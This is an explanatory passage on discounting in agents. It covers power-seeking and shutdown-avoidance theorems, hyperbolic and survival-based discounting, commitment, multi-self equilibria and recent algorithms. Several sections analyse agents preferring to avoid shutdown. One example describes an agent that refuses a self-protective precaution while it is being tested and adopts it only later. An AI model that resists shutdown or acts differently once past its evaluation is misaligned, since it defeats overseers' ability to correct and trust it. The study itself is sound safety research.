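These calculations apply to an agent whose goal is known. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask which choices are optimal for most possible goals. In their main example, an agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left with one place where it can stay, or enter a room on the right with two such places. They assign a reward to each state, then count how many ways of shuffling those rewards among the states make each choice optimal.

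At γ = 0, the agent moves to whichever next state has the highest reward. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is therefore best a third of the time. At γ = 1, where only the long-run average matters, this falls to about 24 percent. The difference is larger in a world with more places to stay. If the agent could reach and stay in any of 99 other places, shutdown would have the highest long-run average 1 percent of the time.

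For γ below 1, Turner and colleagues' proof that agents tend to keep their options open applies only when one choice offers an exact copy of the other's possibilities, a condition they call hard to satisfy. Their broader result on avoiding shutdown, mentioned earlier, covers only γ = 1. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, prove a result in which γ has a more direct effect. They consider a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Many goals could have produced the same behaviour in training. For example, if a game always places a coin at the end of the level, an agent trained on it might have learned to seek the coin or to seek the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar assume the agent has learned,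 at random, one of the goals compatible with its training behaviour.

In the model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once but can return to some other states repeatedly. Let n be the number of states for which the discounted number of visits can exceed 1. If shutdown is the best choice under a goal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of these n states produces a goal under which carrying on is better. Carrying on is therefore better under at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals, which is at least 90 percent if n is 9.

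A higher γ makes n larger because more distant states count. If the agent can enter a state at the next step and stay there, the state counts at any γ above zero. If it takes 11 steps to get there, γ has to be above about 0.835, and if it takes 101 steps, above about 0.967.

The proof requires that rewards are never negative and that the agent can't return to any state it visited in training. It also assumes that the goal is chosen at random from the compatible goals. This is the most doubtful assumption, since training may favour some of those goals over others.

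*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* raises a deeper objection to counting goals, using an example called Dreamland. Suppose the designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, at every γ. A sophisticated agent would presumably regard all those states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will want. The same problem affects the original argument about shutdown. The objection doesn't affect Saklakov's calculation, which follows from the rewards of one particular agent.

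Lowering γ to weaken an agent's motive to stay running can make the agent more reckless, as a short fixed horizon can. This happens in the coin game from Jarne Ornia and colleagues when γ replaces the fixed number of rounds.

The player again starts with $1, and its reward each round is the money it gains or loses. At γ = 0.9, always choosing the safe silver coin is worth 10, while starting with the gold coin and switching to silver after a win is worth 9. At γ = 0.8, the values are 5 and 6.5, so the player starts with the gold coin and takes an even chance of being ruined in the first round.

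## Hyperbolic weights, and why the shape is not the fault

Unlike exponential weights, hyperbolic weights often lead an agent to abandon its plans, as in the choice between $100 and $110. In an example from *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019), an agent weights money by 1/(1 + days of delay), the hyperbolic formula with κ = 1 per day. On Monday it knows that on Tuesday it will choose between receiving 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday.

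| Judged on | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16/2 = 8 | 30/3 = 10 | 30 |
| Tuesday | 16 | 30/2 = 15 | 16 |

Overnight, Tuesday's weight doubles from 1/2 to 1, while Wednesday's rises only from 1/3 to 1/2. Any Wednesday payment between 24 and 32 would produce the same reversal.

The example assumes that the agent can't borrow. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially at that rate. At 10 percent a day, the agent could choose the 30 and borrow 27 against it on Tuesday, which is more than the 16 it could have taken that day. So the reversal mainly affects rewards that an agent can't trade.

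Miller and Yampolskiy expect that if an AI system's preferences emerge unpredictably from its code, the preferences will almost certainly be inconsistent over time, because most ways of discounting are. Most weights that depend on delay are inconsistent, but all weights that depend only on the date are consistent. We can therefore infer little from how many ways of discounting are inconsistent unless we know which kind of weights a system is likely to acquire.

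### Quasi-hyperbolic weights

Economists often use a simpler curve, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Dimitri and van Eijck, in *Time Discounting and Time Consistency*, credit to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and Laibson (1997). The present has a weight of 1, and the following steps have weights

b·γ, b·γ², b·γ³, …

where b and γ are both between 0 and 1. (Economists usually write β for b.) The agent discounts exponentially, except that it also marks down everything that isn't immediate by the factor b.

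With b = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the agent values the 16 at 7.2 on Monday and the 30 at about 12.2, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday the 16 is immediate and keeps its full value, while the 30 is worth 13.5, so the agent takes the 16.

This agent disagrees with its later selves only about how to weigh the present against later dates. It compares any two future dates as an exponential agent would until the earlier one arrives. Its weights have a finite sum, unlike hyperbolic weights, and at long delays they shrink as fast as exponential ones.

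If the agent instead kept the weights it gave each date on Monday, it would be consistent. From Tuesday onwards those weights are b·γ, b·γ² and so on, each γ times the last, so the agent would discount exponentially after its first day. The special treatment of the present makes the agent inconsistent only because the agent applies it again every morning.

Consistency also depends on how often the agent replans. Dimitri and van Eijck describe weights that stay level for a block of steps and then drop by a constant factor. In their example, an employer reviews a salesman's bonus scheme every 12 months, and the employer's weights drop at the same interval. They conclude that this employer never wants to change the original decision. That holds for choices between future payments, because at each review the employer's weights on later dates are all the same multiple of the old ones. But the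 current payment goes back to full weight at each review, so the employer may still change a decision about whether to pay now or later.

### When survival is evidence

In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that an agent can have hyperbolic weights without preferring earlier rewards for their own sake. If an agent cares about all dates equally but faces a constant, known risk of ending, it discounts exponentially, because its chance of lasting t days is e^(−λt), where λ is the risk per day.

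Now suppose the agent doesn't know λ. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that it should then average the exponential curves, weighting each by how likely that value of λ is. If the agent's beliefs about λ have the density e^(−λ), the average is

∫ e^(−λ)·e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + t), integrating over all λ from 0 upwards.

These are the weights in Miller and Yampolskiy's example. On Monday the agent gives itself a 1/2 chance of reaching Tuesday and a 1/3 chance of reaching Wednesday, so the 16 is worth 8 and the 30 is worth 10.

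If the agent is still running on Tuesday, it has evidence that its λ is low, because an agent with a high λ would probably have stopped by then. Its chance of reaching Wednesday is now (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. The 30 is therefore worth 20, which is more than 16, and the agent waits as planned.

Both agents start on Monday with the list of weights 1, 1/2, 1/3. On Tuesday, the agent that changes its mind restarts the list and gives Wednesday half of Tuesday's weight. The agent that keeps its plan moves along the list to 1/2 and 1/3, which gives Wednesday two-thirds of Tuesday's weight. So the reversal comes from restarting the list each day, as the theorem on columns of the discount matrix implies.

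Miller and Yampolskiy's own remedy also avoids restarting the curve. They replace the weight 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the agent adopted the new formula. On Tuesday m is 1, so Tuesday and Wednesday again have weights of 1/2 and 1/3.

Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proved that an agent that updates its beliefs correctly keeps to its plans if and only if its pure time preference is exponential. Pure time preference is the discounting that remains after allowing for risk, and the result holds whatever pattern the risk follows.

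In one of Halevy's examples, promises are either sound or empty. Suppose someone thinks 20 percent of promises are empty. They prefer $100 in hand to a promise of $110 tomorrow, which is worth $88 to them. They also prefer a promise of $110 in 31 days, worth $88, to a promise of $100 in 30 days, worth $80. If the $100 turns up on day 30, they know the promise was sound, so they wait for the $110. Their answers on the first day match those in the familiar experiments, but they never change their choice.

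The risk of literal death is a less convincing source of such preferences in people, because it rises with age after childhood. Halevy shows that learning can outweigh ageing if people don't know how frail they are, since each year they survive suggests that they are robust. In the simplest version of the model, this happens only if the average risk people expect at the start is greater than the rate at which the risk grows. If the risk doubles every eight years, it grows by about 9 percent a year, so people would have to start out expecting a yearly risk of death above 9 percent, which is far higher than most young adults face. Doubt about whether others will pay is a more plausible explanation, and Halevy intends "uncertain lifetime" to cover it.

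### Two meanings of hyperbolic discounting

Dasgupta and Maskin point out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that "hyperbolic discounting" has two meanings. Some writers use it for a comparison between two different choices, one about the near future and one about the distant future. Others use it for a single choice that a person faces at two different times. Sozou's model explains the first pattern but not the second.

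Sozou, quoted by Dimitri and van Eijck, describes someone who would rather have cake now than a promise of wine in a month, but would rather have wine in three months than cake in two. Suppose the wine is worth 1.5 times as much as the cake and the weights are 1/(1 + months). Today, cake now is worth 1 and wine in a month 0.75, while cake in two months is worth 0.33 and wine in three months 0.375. Sozou is right that these preferences needn't be inconsistent, since the person holds them all on the same day.

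Two months later, someone who has learned from surviving gives the wine a weight of (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4. The wine is then worth 1.125 cakes, so they still wait for it. Someone who restarts the curve gives it a weight of 1/2 and takes the cake. Researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to the choices of people and language models, but a curve fitted to choices made on one day doesn't show which of these two ways the chooser will weigh the wine later.

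Dasgupta and Maskin write that in Sozou's model a person should become even more resolved to stick to the plan as the date approaches. In the example with 16 and 30, the gap between the values of the two payments grows from 2 on Monday to 4 on Tuesday. But both values have doubled, so the later payment is worth 1.25 times the earlier one on both days, and the agent's preference is exactly as strong as before.

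Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation produces real reversals, and does so with an exponential discount for risk. In their example, a blackbird can watch only one of two bushes while it waits for fruit to ripen. For a simplified version, suppose that:

- the raspberries are worth 10 and will be ripe in two days at the latest;
- the blackberries are worth 12 and will be ripe in three days at the latest;
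- each has an even chance of ripening early, tomorrow;
- each day there is a 20 percent chance that crows eat everything.

At first the blackberries are worth about 7.9 on average and the raspberries 7.2, so the bird prefers the blackberries. If neither bush has ripened by tomorrow, the raspberries are worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the blackberries 0.8² × 12, or about 7.7, so the bird now prefers the raspberries. The blackberries have lost more because much of their appeal was the chance of getting them two days early.

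The bird isn't inconsistent, since it could have planned from the start to switch if the fruit didn't ripen early. So an agent that switches from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one doesn't necessarily have hyperbolic weights and hasn't necessarily broken a plan. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution has given animals and people urges that suit such situations. These urges can mislead them when a reward has a definite date, and only then are the reversals inconsistent.

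### An agent that looks further ahead as it ages

An agent that moves along a hyperbolic curve instead of restarting it keeps to its plans, but its concern for the future doesn't stay bounded. The curve is steep at first and almost flat later. On its first day, an agent with the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on cares half as much about tomorrow as about today. On its 100th day, the two weights are 1/100 and 1/101, so it cares roughly 99 percent as much. On its 1,000th day, the figure is roughly 99.9 percent.

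The agent that learns from survival changes in the same way. It starts out expecting a risk of 1 per day on average, and after surviving t days it expects 1/(1 + t). The longer it survives, the safer it believes it is, and the more it cares about distant rewards.

Power weights, t^(−β), have the same effect. Hutter measures how far ahead an agent looks by the distance within which half of its remaining weight lies. This distance is constant with exponential weights, but with power weights it is about (2^(1/(β−1)) − 1) times the agent's age.

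| Agent's age in steps | Exponential, γ = 0.99 | Power, β = 2 | Power, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 | about 10 | about 30 |
| 100 | 69 | about 100 | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 69 | about 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 69 | about 10,000 | about 30,000 |

Hutter regards the growing horizon as an advantage, because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance. He remarks that people seem to plan for perhaps as many years as they have already lived. A growing horizon also helps an agent to learn. An agent that discounts exponentially may settle on the worse of two slot machines forever, because finding out more reduces its reward now and most of the benefit lies beyond its horizon. With weights close to t^(−2), the agent's horizon grows until the information is worth the lost reward.

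The same growth is a problem for a designer who wants to limit an agent's ambitions. The precaution discussed earlier gives up one step of reward to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of shutdown. If the agent gives date t the weight 1/(t(t+1)), which is close to t^(−2) and easier to add up, then at age k its remaining weights add up to k + 1 times the weight of the current step. The precaution is therefore not worth taking before age 999, when the agent is indifferent, and is worth taking at every later age. An exponential agent with γ = 0.99 would never take it.

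The agent planned from the beginning to start protecting itself at step 1,000, so it hasn't changed its mind when it does. But a designer who tested it only during its first few hundred steps would see it refuse the precaution every time.

Restarting the discount curve at every step would keep the agent's outlook the same at every age, but the agent would abandon its plans. Only exponential weights let an agent discount the future while keeping its outlook constant and sticking to its plans.

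### Simulated agents that put off leaving

Lamont and colleagues compared these schemes using AIXIjs, a program for running simple simulated agents in a web browser. Their agent had an exact model of its environment and could take two actions. Action 0 gave a reward of 4 immediately. Action 1 gave nothing until the agent had taken it six times in a row, and then gave a reward of 1,000. Each run lasted 200 steps.

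An agent that always takes action 1 completes 33 rounds and earns 33,000. One that always takes action 0 earned 792 in the simulation. After every step, the researchers recorded the agent's current plan. They counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the plan made one step earlier.

With exponential weights, the agent was never inconsistent. It earned 792 when γ was 0.4 or less and 33,000 when γ was 0.6 or more, and it wavered between the two policies at 0.5.

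The researchers tested hyperbolic weights with κ from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2. At every value except 1.8, the agent either always went for the 1,000 or never did, so it didn't break any plan. At κ = 1.8, it planned 0111111000, which means taking the 4 once and then spending six steps earning the 1,000. The final zeros appear because the agent planned only ten steps ahead, too few for a second round. The agent made this same plan at each of the 200 steps, so it kept taking the 4 and never went for the 1,000.

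The published formula doesn't produce this result. At κ = 1.8, a reward five steps away has the weight 1/(1 + 1.8 × 5) = 1/10, and one six steps away has the weight 1/11.8. The two plans compare as follows:

- Leaving at once is worth 1,000/10 = 100.
- Taking the 4 and then leaving is worth 4 + 1,000/11.8, or about 89.

The small rewards after the 1,000 add only about 1 to each figure. An agent that followed the formula would therefore leave immediately.

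The two versions of the paper also differ on the other values of κ. The full paper reports that the agent ignored the 1,000 when κ was below 1.8 and pursued it when κ was above 1.8. Lamont and colleagues report the opposite in the conference abstract, which makes more sense because a larger κ means a more impatient agent.

The behaviour is real, but the formula produces it only when κ is above about 8. At κ = 10, leaving at once is worth 1,000/51, or about 19.6, and taking the 4 first is worth 4 + 1,000/61, or about 20.4. The agent therefore plans to take one 4 and then leave, but because its weights depend only on delay, it makes the same calculation at every step.

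In the power-discounting experiment, with β = 1.01, the agent earned 15,412. It took the reward of 4 for about 100 steps, then alternated between that and the reward of 1,000, and finally pursued only the 1,000. The researchers detected no inconsistent actions and attributed the change to the agent's growing horizon.

But the formula gives a different result here too. At step 1, the 1,000 arrives on date 6 and is worth about 164, while seven steps of taking the 4 are worth about 10, so the agent should have left immediately. With β = 1.01, an agent is extremely farsighted from the start, since half of its weight lies beyond about 10^30 times its age.

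In the exponential runs, too, the agent was less patient than its weights imply. At γ = 0.4, pursuing the 1,000 is worth about 10.3 and taking the 4s for ever about 6.7, yet the agent took the 4s. One possible cause is the planning algorithm, which estimated each action's value by sampling sequences of later actions. Few random sequences contain six correct moves in a row, so the algorithm may have undervalued the large reward. The experiments therefore illustrate the kinds of behaviour the theory predicts, but don't confirm the values of κ, γ or β at which each occurs.

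A larger β does make the agent delay in this environment, but unlike the procrastinating agent, it keeps to its plan. With β = 3, taking the 4 at step 1 and then leaving is worth about 4 + 1,000/7³ = 6.9, while leaving at once is worth about 1,000/6³ = 4.6. The agent therefore plans to wait one step and then leave, which is the same plan the hyperbolic agent with κ = 10 makes. At step 2, leaving is worth 1,000/7³, or about 2.9, and waiting one more step is worth 4/2³ + 1,000/8³, or about 2.5, so the agent leaves.

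### Averaging different discount rates

When people with different exponential discount factors decide together, as in the earlier example, their combined curve is also steep at first and flatter later. Suppose two people have factors of 0.8 and 0.4 a year and an equal say. The group's factor is the average, 0.6, between this year and next, but almost 0.8 between the tenth year and the eleventh, because the impatient member gives both of those later years almost no weight and the patient member effectively decides. If a group has many members whose rates are spread in the same way as Sozou's possible values of λ, its average curve is exactly hyperbolic.

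Millner and Heal discuss an experiment by Jackson and Yariv (2014), who asked people to choose payments on behalf of groups like this. People chose between 105 in the first period and 160 in the second, and between 105 in the second period and 160 in the third.

With discount factors of 0.8 and 0.4, the first choice is between 105 and 160 × 0.6 = 96, so the group takes the earlier payment. Seen from the first period, the second choice is between 105 × 0.6 = 63 and 160 × (0.8² + 0.4²)/2 = 64, so the group prefers to wait. Almost everyone in the experiment switched similarly between choices, and Jackson and Yariv concluded that the participants' collective preferences were inconsistent.

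Millner and Heal object that the subjects made each choice only once. The switch shows that the subjects' preferences weren't stationary. To test consistency, the researchers would have had to let the first period pass and then ask them again about the second and third.

Again, the group keeps its plan only if the patient member's share in the decision grows. With equal shares in the second period, the earlier payment is worth 105 and the later one 96, so the group takes the earlier one. If the group instead multiplies each share by that member's discount factor and rescales the shares to sum to one, the patient member's share becomes 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3. The group's discount factor is then also 2/3, so the later payment is worth about 107 and the group waits.

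Updating on survival involves the same arithmetic. If an agent thinks its yearly chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, and it survives a year, the probability that the chance is 0.8 rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The agent's survival is evidence for this change, but a year's passing doesn't show that the group's patient member was right, so the members have to accept the shift in advance.

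The same applies to a planner who is unsure which discount rate is correct. Halevy mentions Weitzman's work on a discount rate that is constant but unknown, and Azfar's observation that such a rate leads to inconsistent choices. As time passes, the planner learns something about a risk of death but nothing about how much the future ought to matter.

Millner and Heal describe the consistent group in a way that keeps everyone's share constant. If each member's welfare is their lifetime total, discounted from the first year, equal shares lead to the same decisions. The impatient member's later years then count for little because that member gave them little weight at the start.

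Millner and Heal also reinterpret a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues (2014), who rejected the idea that households discount with a single constant factor. Adams and colleagues found considerable support for a model in which members have different factors and their shares shift over time, and took this as evidence that differences between members make households inconsistent. Millner and Heal think a consistent household would need these shares to shift.

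Averaging makes it harder to keep an agent's concern for the future bounded, because even a small, slowly decaying component dominates at long delays. Suppose a designer averages two sets of exponential weights, giving a 99 percent share to γ = 0.9 and a 1 percent share to γ = 0.999. The first set contributes 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 to the total weight and the second contributes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the 1 percent share accounts for slightly more than half of the total. It accounts for more than 99 percent of the weight on a reward 100 steps away.

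## How an inconsistent agent deals with its later selves

Agents with moving windows or hyperbolic weights often abandon their plans, and in most of the examples so far they didn't foresee this. An agent that knows its own discount matrix can work out what it will want at every later step and take this into account.

Strotz described the possible responses in 1955, and Robert Pollak developed the analysis in 1968. A naive agent follows its current best plan and wrongly assumes that it will carry the plan out. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and chooses its best action given that prediction. A committed agent binds itself to its original plan. Writers on the subject often treat the agent at each step as a separate "self" with its own preferences.

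### Three responses to one choice

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the problem with a choice over three steps. At step 1, the agent can take a reward of 4 and get nothing afterwards, or take a reward of 1 and continue. If it continues, at step 2 it can take 3 and stop, or take 1 and get 3 at step 3.

At step 1, the agent gives dates 1, 2 and 3 the weights 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it gives dates 2 and 3 the weights 3 and 1. (Some of these weights are above 1, but only their ratios matter.)

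| Rewards on dates 1, 2 and 3 | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

The naive agent continues at step 1 because it plans to wait for the last reward, which would be worth 9. At step 2 it prefers to take the 3 immediately, so by its original weights it ends up with only 5.

The sophisticated agent works backwards. It sees that it would take the 3 at step 2, so continuing is worth only 5. It takes the 4 at step 1 instead, which is worth 8. The committed agent continues, has to wait at step 2, and gets the full 9.

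A sophisticated agent correctly predicts its later choices, but the result is still wasteful. Waiting for the last reward is worth 9 at step 1 and 6 at step 2, while taking the 4 is worth 8 at step 1 and 0 at step 2. The agent would therefore prefer waiting to taking the 4, by its weights at either step. But it can't get the last reward without binding itself, because at step 2 it would take the 3.

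### What commitment is worth

Suppose that the agent must give up c units of its reward at step 1 to bind itself. Each unit has a weight of 2, so binding is worthwhile if 9 − 2c is greater than 8, or c is below 1/2. In general, a sophisticated agent will give up at most the difference in value, under its current weights, between its best plan and what it would otherwise do. A naive agent won't give up anything, because it already expects to get 9.

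The binding also has to hold when the agent later tries to escape it. At step 2, the agent values waiting at 6 and taking the reward of 3 at 9, because each unit of reward at that step has a weight of 3. It would therefore give up as much as 1 unit to free itself. If it can escape by giving up less than that, the binding is useless, and a sophisticated agent won't give up any reward to set it up.

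A fine of slightly more than 1 unit for taking the 3 would be enough to make the agent wait, so it doesn't have to make the tempting choice impossible. It could also try saving its reward from step 1 as a bonus to collect at step 2 only if it waits. But the bonus would have to be the whole unit, which changes the rewards to 0, 2 and 3. At step 1 these are worth 8, which is no more than taking the 4 is worth.

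If the tempting reward were only 1 instead of 3, the agent would wait at step 2 without any binding, so at step 1 it would continue and get 9. A sophisticated agent can therefore gain when one of its later options gets worse. Lattimore and Hutter use this to prove that sophisticated planning isn't just ordinary planning with different weights. They let chance decide whether the tempting reward is 3 or 1. The sophisticated agent takes the 4 if the reward is 3 and continues if it is 1. An agent that maximises a single weighted sum would act the same way in both cases, because worsening an option it wasn't going to take gives it no reason to change its choice.

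The classic example of binding is Ulysses, who told his crew to tie him to the mast because he knew what he would want when he heard the Sirens. An artificial agent may be able to bind itself more directly by rewriting its own discount weights.

### An equilibrium among selves

When the agent can't bind itself, Lattimore and Hutter treat its situation as a game with one player for each time step. The player at step t chooses only the action at that step, and values the whole stream of rewards by the time-t weights. A policy π is an equilibrium if, for every step t and every possible history up to then,

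V(t,π) ≥ V(t,π′) for every policy π′ that differs from π only at step t,

where V(t,π) is the value of following π from that history under the time-t weights. In other words, no single self can gain by deviating if all the others keep to the policy. Game theorists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The condition applies even to histories that the agent never reaches. In the three-step example, the equilibrium policy is to take the 4 at step 1, and to take the 3 if the agent reaches step 2. Continuing and then waiting fails, because the agent at step 2 would gain 3 by deviating. Continuing and then taking the 3 also fails, because the agent at step 1 would gain 3 by taking the 4 instead.

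If the agent's weights are time-consistent, an equilibrium policy is worth as much as the best plan, so the agent gains nothing by committing to a plan in advance.

In a problem with a last step, the agent can find an equilibrium by working backwards, as it did above. Without a last step it has nowhere to start, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists for every discount matrix. They make the same assumptions as for their consistency theorem. The proof has three main steps:

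1. For each date T, change the problem so that all rewards after T are zero. The changed problem has a last step that matters, so working backwards gives an equilibrium policy for it.
2. This produces an endless list of policies, one for each T. At step 1 there are only finitely many possible actions, so infinitely many policies on the list agree about step 1. Among those, infinitely many also agree about step 2, and so on. Following this common behaviour at every step defines a single policy π.
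3. Suppose that some self could gain by deviating from π. Rewards in the distant future hardly affect this gain, so the same deviation would also be profitable in a changed problem with a late enough T, where the policy agrees with π for a long time. But the policy for that problem is an equilibrium, so no such deviation exists.

A problem can have several equilibria, and the agent may do better in one than in another. In the collecting game, where an agent with a two-step window can take a reward of k/(k+1) once, the naive agent waits for ever. A sophisticated agent at step k reasons as follows:

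- If it would collect at step k+1, it should wait now, because the next reward is larger and counts equally.
- If it would wait at step k+1, it should collect now, because any later reward is outside the window.

Collecting and waiting must therefore alternate. In one equilibrium the agent collects at odd steps, so it gets 1/2 at step 1. In the other it collects at even steps, so it gets 2/3 at step 2. By the same reasoning, with a window of H steps the collecting steps are exactly H apart, which gives H equilibria. If H is 1,000, the agent could receive as little as 1/2 or as much as 1,000/1,001, depending on the equilibrium.

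Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent should wait at step 1, because it moves first and prefers the equilibrium worth 2/3. But this works only if the agent at step 2 expects to wait at step 3, because if it expects to collect at step 3, it will wait again. They remark that there is surprisingly little research on how the players would settle on one equilibrium, and they count this as another reason to give agents consistent weights.

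A sophisticated agent also has to know exactly how its weights will change at every later step. A designer who programs a fixed formula can give the agent this knowledge, but an agent that learned its weights through training might not have it.

### Finding an equilibrium by computer

The existence proof gives no practical way to compute an equilibrium in a problem that never ends. Several papers from 2026 try to provide one. They mostly look for policies that depend only on the current time and situation, because a policy that depends on the entire history is too large to store.

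This restriction makes equilibria harder to find. Cao and Wang (2026) note in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* that a deterministic equilibrium may not exist even when the number of situations is finite. This doesn't contradict the theorem above, because the theorem allows policies that depend on the whole history, including the number of steps so far.

One of Cao and Wang's examples helps explain the difficulty. An agent is in a state that costs it 2 at every step. It can leave for good, but leaving costs an extra 4. The agent's weight on a cost n steps away is the average of 0.99^n and 0.01^n, so the weight halves after one step and then falls very slowly.

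Suppose first that the agent must either stay or leave and follows the same rule at every step. Neither rule is an equilibrium, because the agent would break it today. If the rule is to leave, an agent that stays today will leave at the next step, which costs half of 6, or 3, as judged today. That is less than the extra 4 for leaving today, so the agent stays. If the rule is to stay, the future costs about 99, so the agent leaves.

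The agent can solve this by counting steps or by randomising. If it counts steps, leaving at every third step is an equilibrium. It stays when the next chance to leave is one or two steps away, because its future loss is then about 3 or 3.9 respectively. It leaves when the next chance is three steps away, because the loss is then about 4.9. If it doesn't count steps, it can leave with a probability of about 48 percent at each step. Its future loss is then exactly 4, which makes it indifferent between staying and leaving.

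To prove that such randomised equilibria exist in general, Cao and Wang use entropy regularisation. They give the agent a small bonus for spreading its choices over many actions, with a number λ setting the size of the bonus. The agent's best response is then to choose each action with a probability proportional to

exp(value of the action / λ).

These probabilities change smoothly with the agent's expectations about its later selves, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that some policy is the best response to itself. As λ shrinks to zero, a sequence of these policies approaches an equilibrium of the original problem.

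Earlier researchers had used this method for problems with finitely many situations. Cao and Wang extend it to problems with infinitely many situations and rewards without an upper limit, assuming that neither the rewards nor the movement between situations grows too quickly. *Equilibrium under Time-Inconsistency* (2026) uses the same method in continuous time.

Equilibrium has to be defined differently in continuous time, because a self that acts for only an instant has no effect on the outcome. Researchers let the self deviate for a short period h, divide its gain by h, and check whether the result stays positive as h shrinks to zero. *Variance strikes back* (2025) describes the definition for discrete steps as widely agreed, but there are weaker and stronger versions for continuous time.

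Cao and Wang compute an equilibrium using policy iteration, a standard algorithm. It repeatedly calculates what the future would be worth if the agent always followed its current policy, then replaces that policy with the best response to this future. In an ordinary consistent problem, each new policy is at least as good as the last, but this isn't guaranteed with inconsistent weights because the algorithm no longer maximises a single value.

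Cao and Wang prove that the algorithm converges exponentially fast if the agent discounts strongly enough relative to λ. The policy it has reached after n rounds is then nearly an equilibrium of the original problem, with an error of at most a constant times

λ(1 + |ln λ|) + θ^(n−1)·(the error of the initial guess).

The first part comes from the entropy bonus and shrinks as λ does. But θ is proportional to 1/λ, so a smaller bonus slows the algorithm, and the guarantee no longer holds once θ reaches 1. In a test with six situations, λ = 2.5 and weights that averaged 0.85^n and 0.10^n, the change from one round to the next shrank roughly exponentially.

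In the example of the unpleasant state, with λ = 0.01, when the algorithm estimates a future cost of about 51, the best response is to leave almost immediately, which reduces the estimate to about 3. The best response to 3 is to stay almost every time, which raises the estimate to about 51 again. Cao and Wang prove that the algorithm repeats this cycle for ever, even though an equilibrium exists.

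In *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove that policy iteration converges exponentially in continuous time for any smooth discount function if the problem has a fixed end. Without an end, their proof also needs strong discounting. They assume that rewards and rates of change are bounded, and that the agent can influence the average direction in which its situation moves but not how much it fluctuates.

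Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on two financial problems, each with three different utility functions. In one, a manager on a two-year contract decides how much effort to put in. In the other, a retired person decides how much to withdraw from an account. Both people discount by the average of two exponentials, with rates of 0.1 and 1 a year. In every case the algorithm approached a solution the researchers computed separately. The retirement problem has no fixed end, and the proof doesn't specify how strong the discounting must be, so it is unclear whether the theorem covers that problem.

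These algorithms need a complete mathematical description of the environment. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (Guo, Huang and Yu, 2026) presents one that learns from experience instead. It first treats its predictions about the agent's later behaviour as fixed, which turns the task into an ordinary consistent problem with a modified reward. It then improves the policy a little for that problem, updates the predictions to match the new policy, and repeats. Guo, Huang and Yu prove that the predictions converge for a given policy, but they do not prove that the whole algorithm reaches an equilibrium.

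They also tested it on two investment problems whose equilibria are known. In the first, an investor wants high expected wealth with low variance, which leads to inconsistency even without discounting. In the second, an investor tries to match a market index and discounts by a mixture of two exponentials. The learned policies closely matched the known solutions, but the researchers had built much of the solutions' mathematical form into the program, which made the task easier. In the index problem, the results varied considerably more between runs than with ordinary exponential discounting.

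So far, researchers have shown that sophisticated planning is possible in small, well-understood problems. Their algorithms do not determine which equilibrium an agent should choose when there are several.

### The exploitation argument

Many economists and philosophers regard inconsistent discounting as irrational as well as inconvenient. Their main argument is that other people could exploit an agent that discounts in this way:

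1. The agent weights rewards by their delay, and its weights aren't exponential. For some pairs of rewards, it prefers the later one when both are far away and the earlier one when both are close.
2. Its preferences, stated in delays, stay the same over time. It will therefore change its mind as the rewards approach.
3. It will pay for an exchange whenever it prefers what it would receive.
4. A trader who knows this can offer it one exchange before it changes its mind and another afterwards.
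5. An agent is irrational if someone can make it lose money for certain and get nothing in return.

On Monday, the hyperbolic agent prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday, but on Tuesday it prefers the 16. Suppose it starts with a right to the 16. On Monday the two payments are worth 8 and 10 to it, so it pays 1 to exchange the 16 for the 30. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it pays 0.50 to change back. It now has the right it started with and is 1.50 poorer.

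*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* notes that people often omit the second premise. Without that premise, the agent might never change its mind, in which case nobody could exploit it. The argument therefore doesn't apply to an agent that keeps the weight it originally gave each date.

The third premise is true of naive agents but not of sophisticated ones. On Monday, a sophisticated agent foresees that it would later pay to change back. Making both exchanges would leave it with 8 − 1 − 0.25 = 6.75 by Monday's weights, which is less than the 8 it keeps by refusing, so it refuses. It would still pay up to 2 on Monday to bind itself to the 30. A seller who charges 1.90 for this hasn't cheated the agent, because on Monday it prefers the 30 even at that price.

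The fourth premise assumes a trader who notices even very small inconsistencies. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* describes someone who discounts by 5 percent at every step except one, where the rate is 4.99 percent. A trader could make only about a cent on every $100 from the difference. It seems harsh to call this person irrational when they will probably never meet such a trader.

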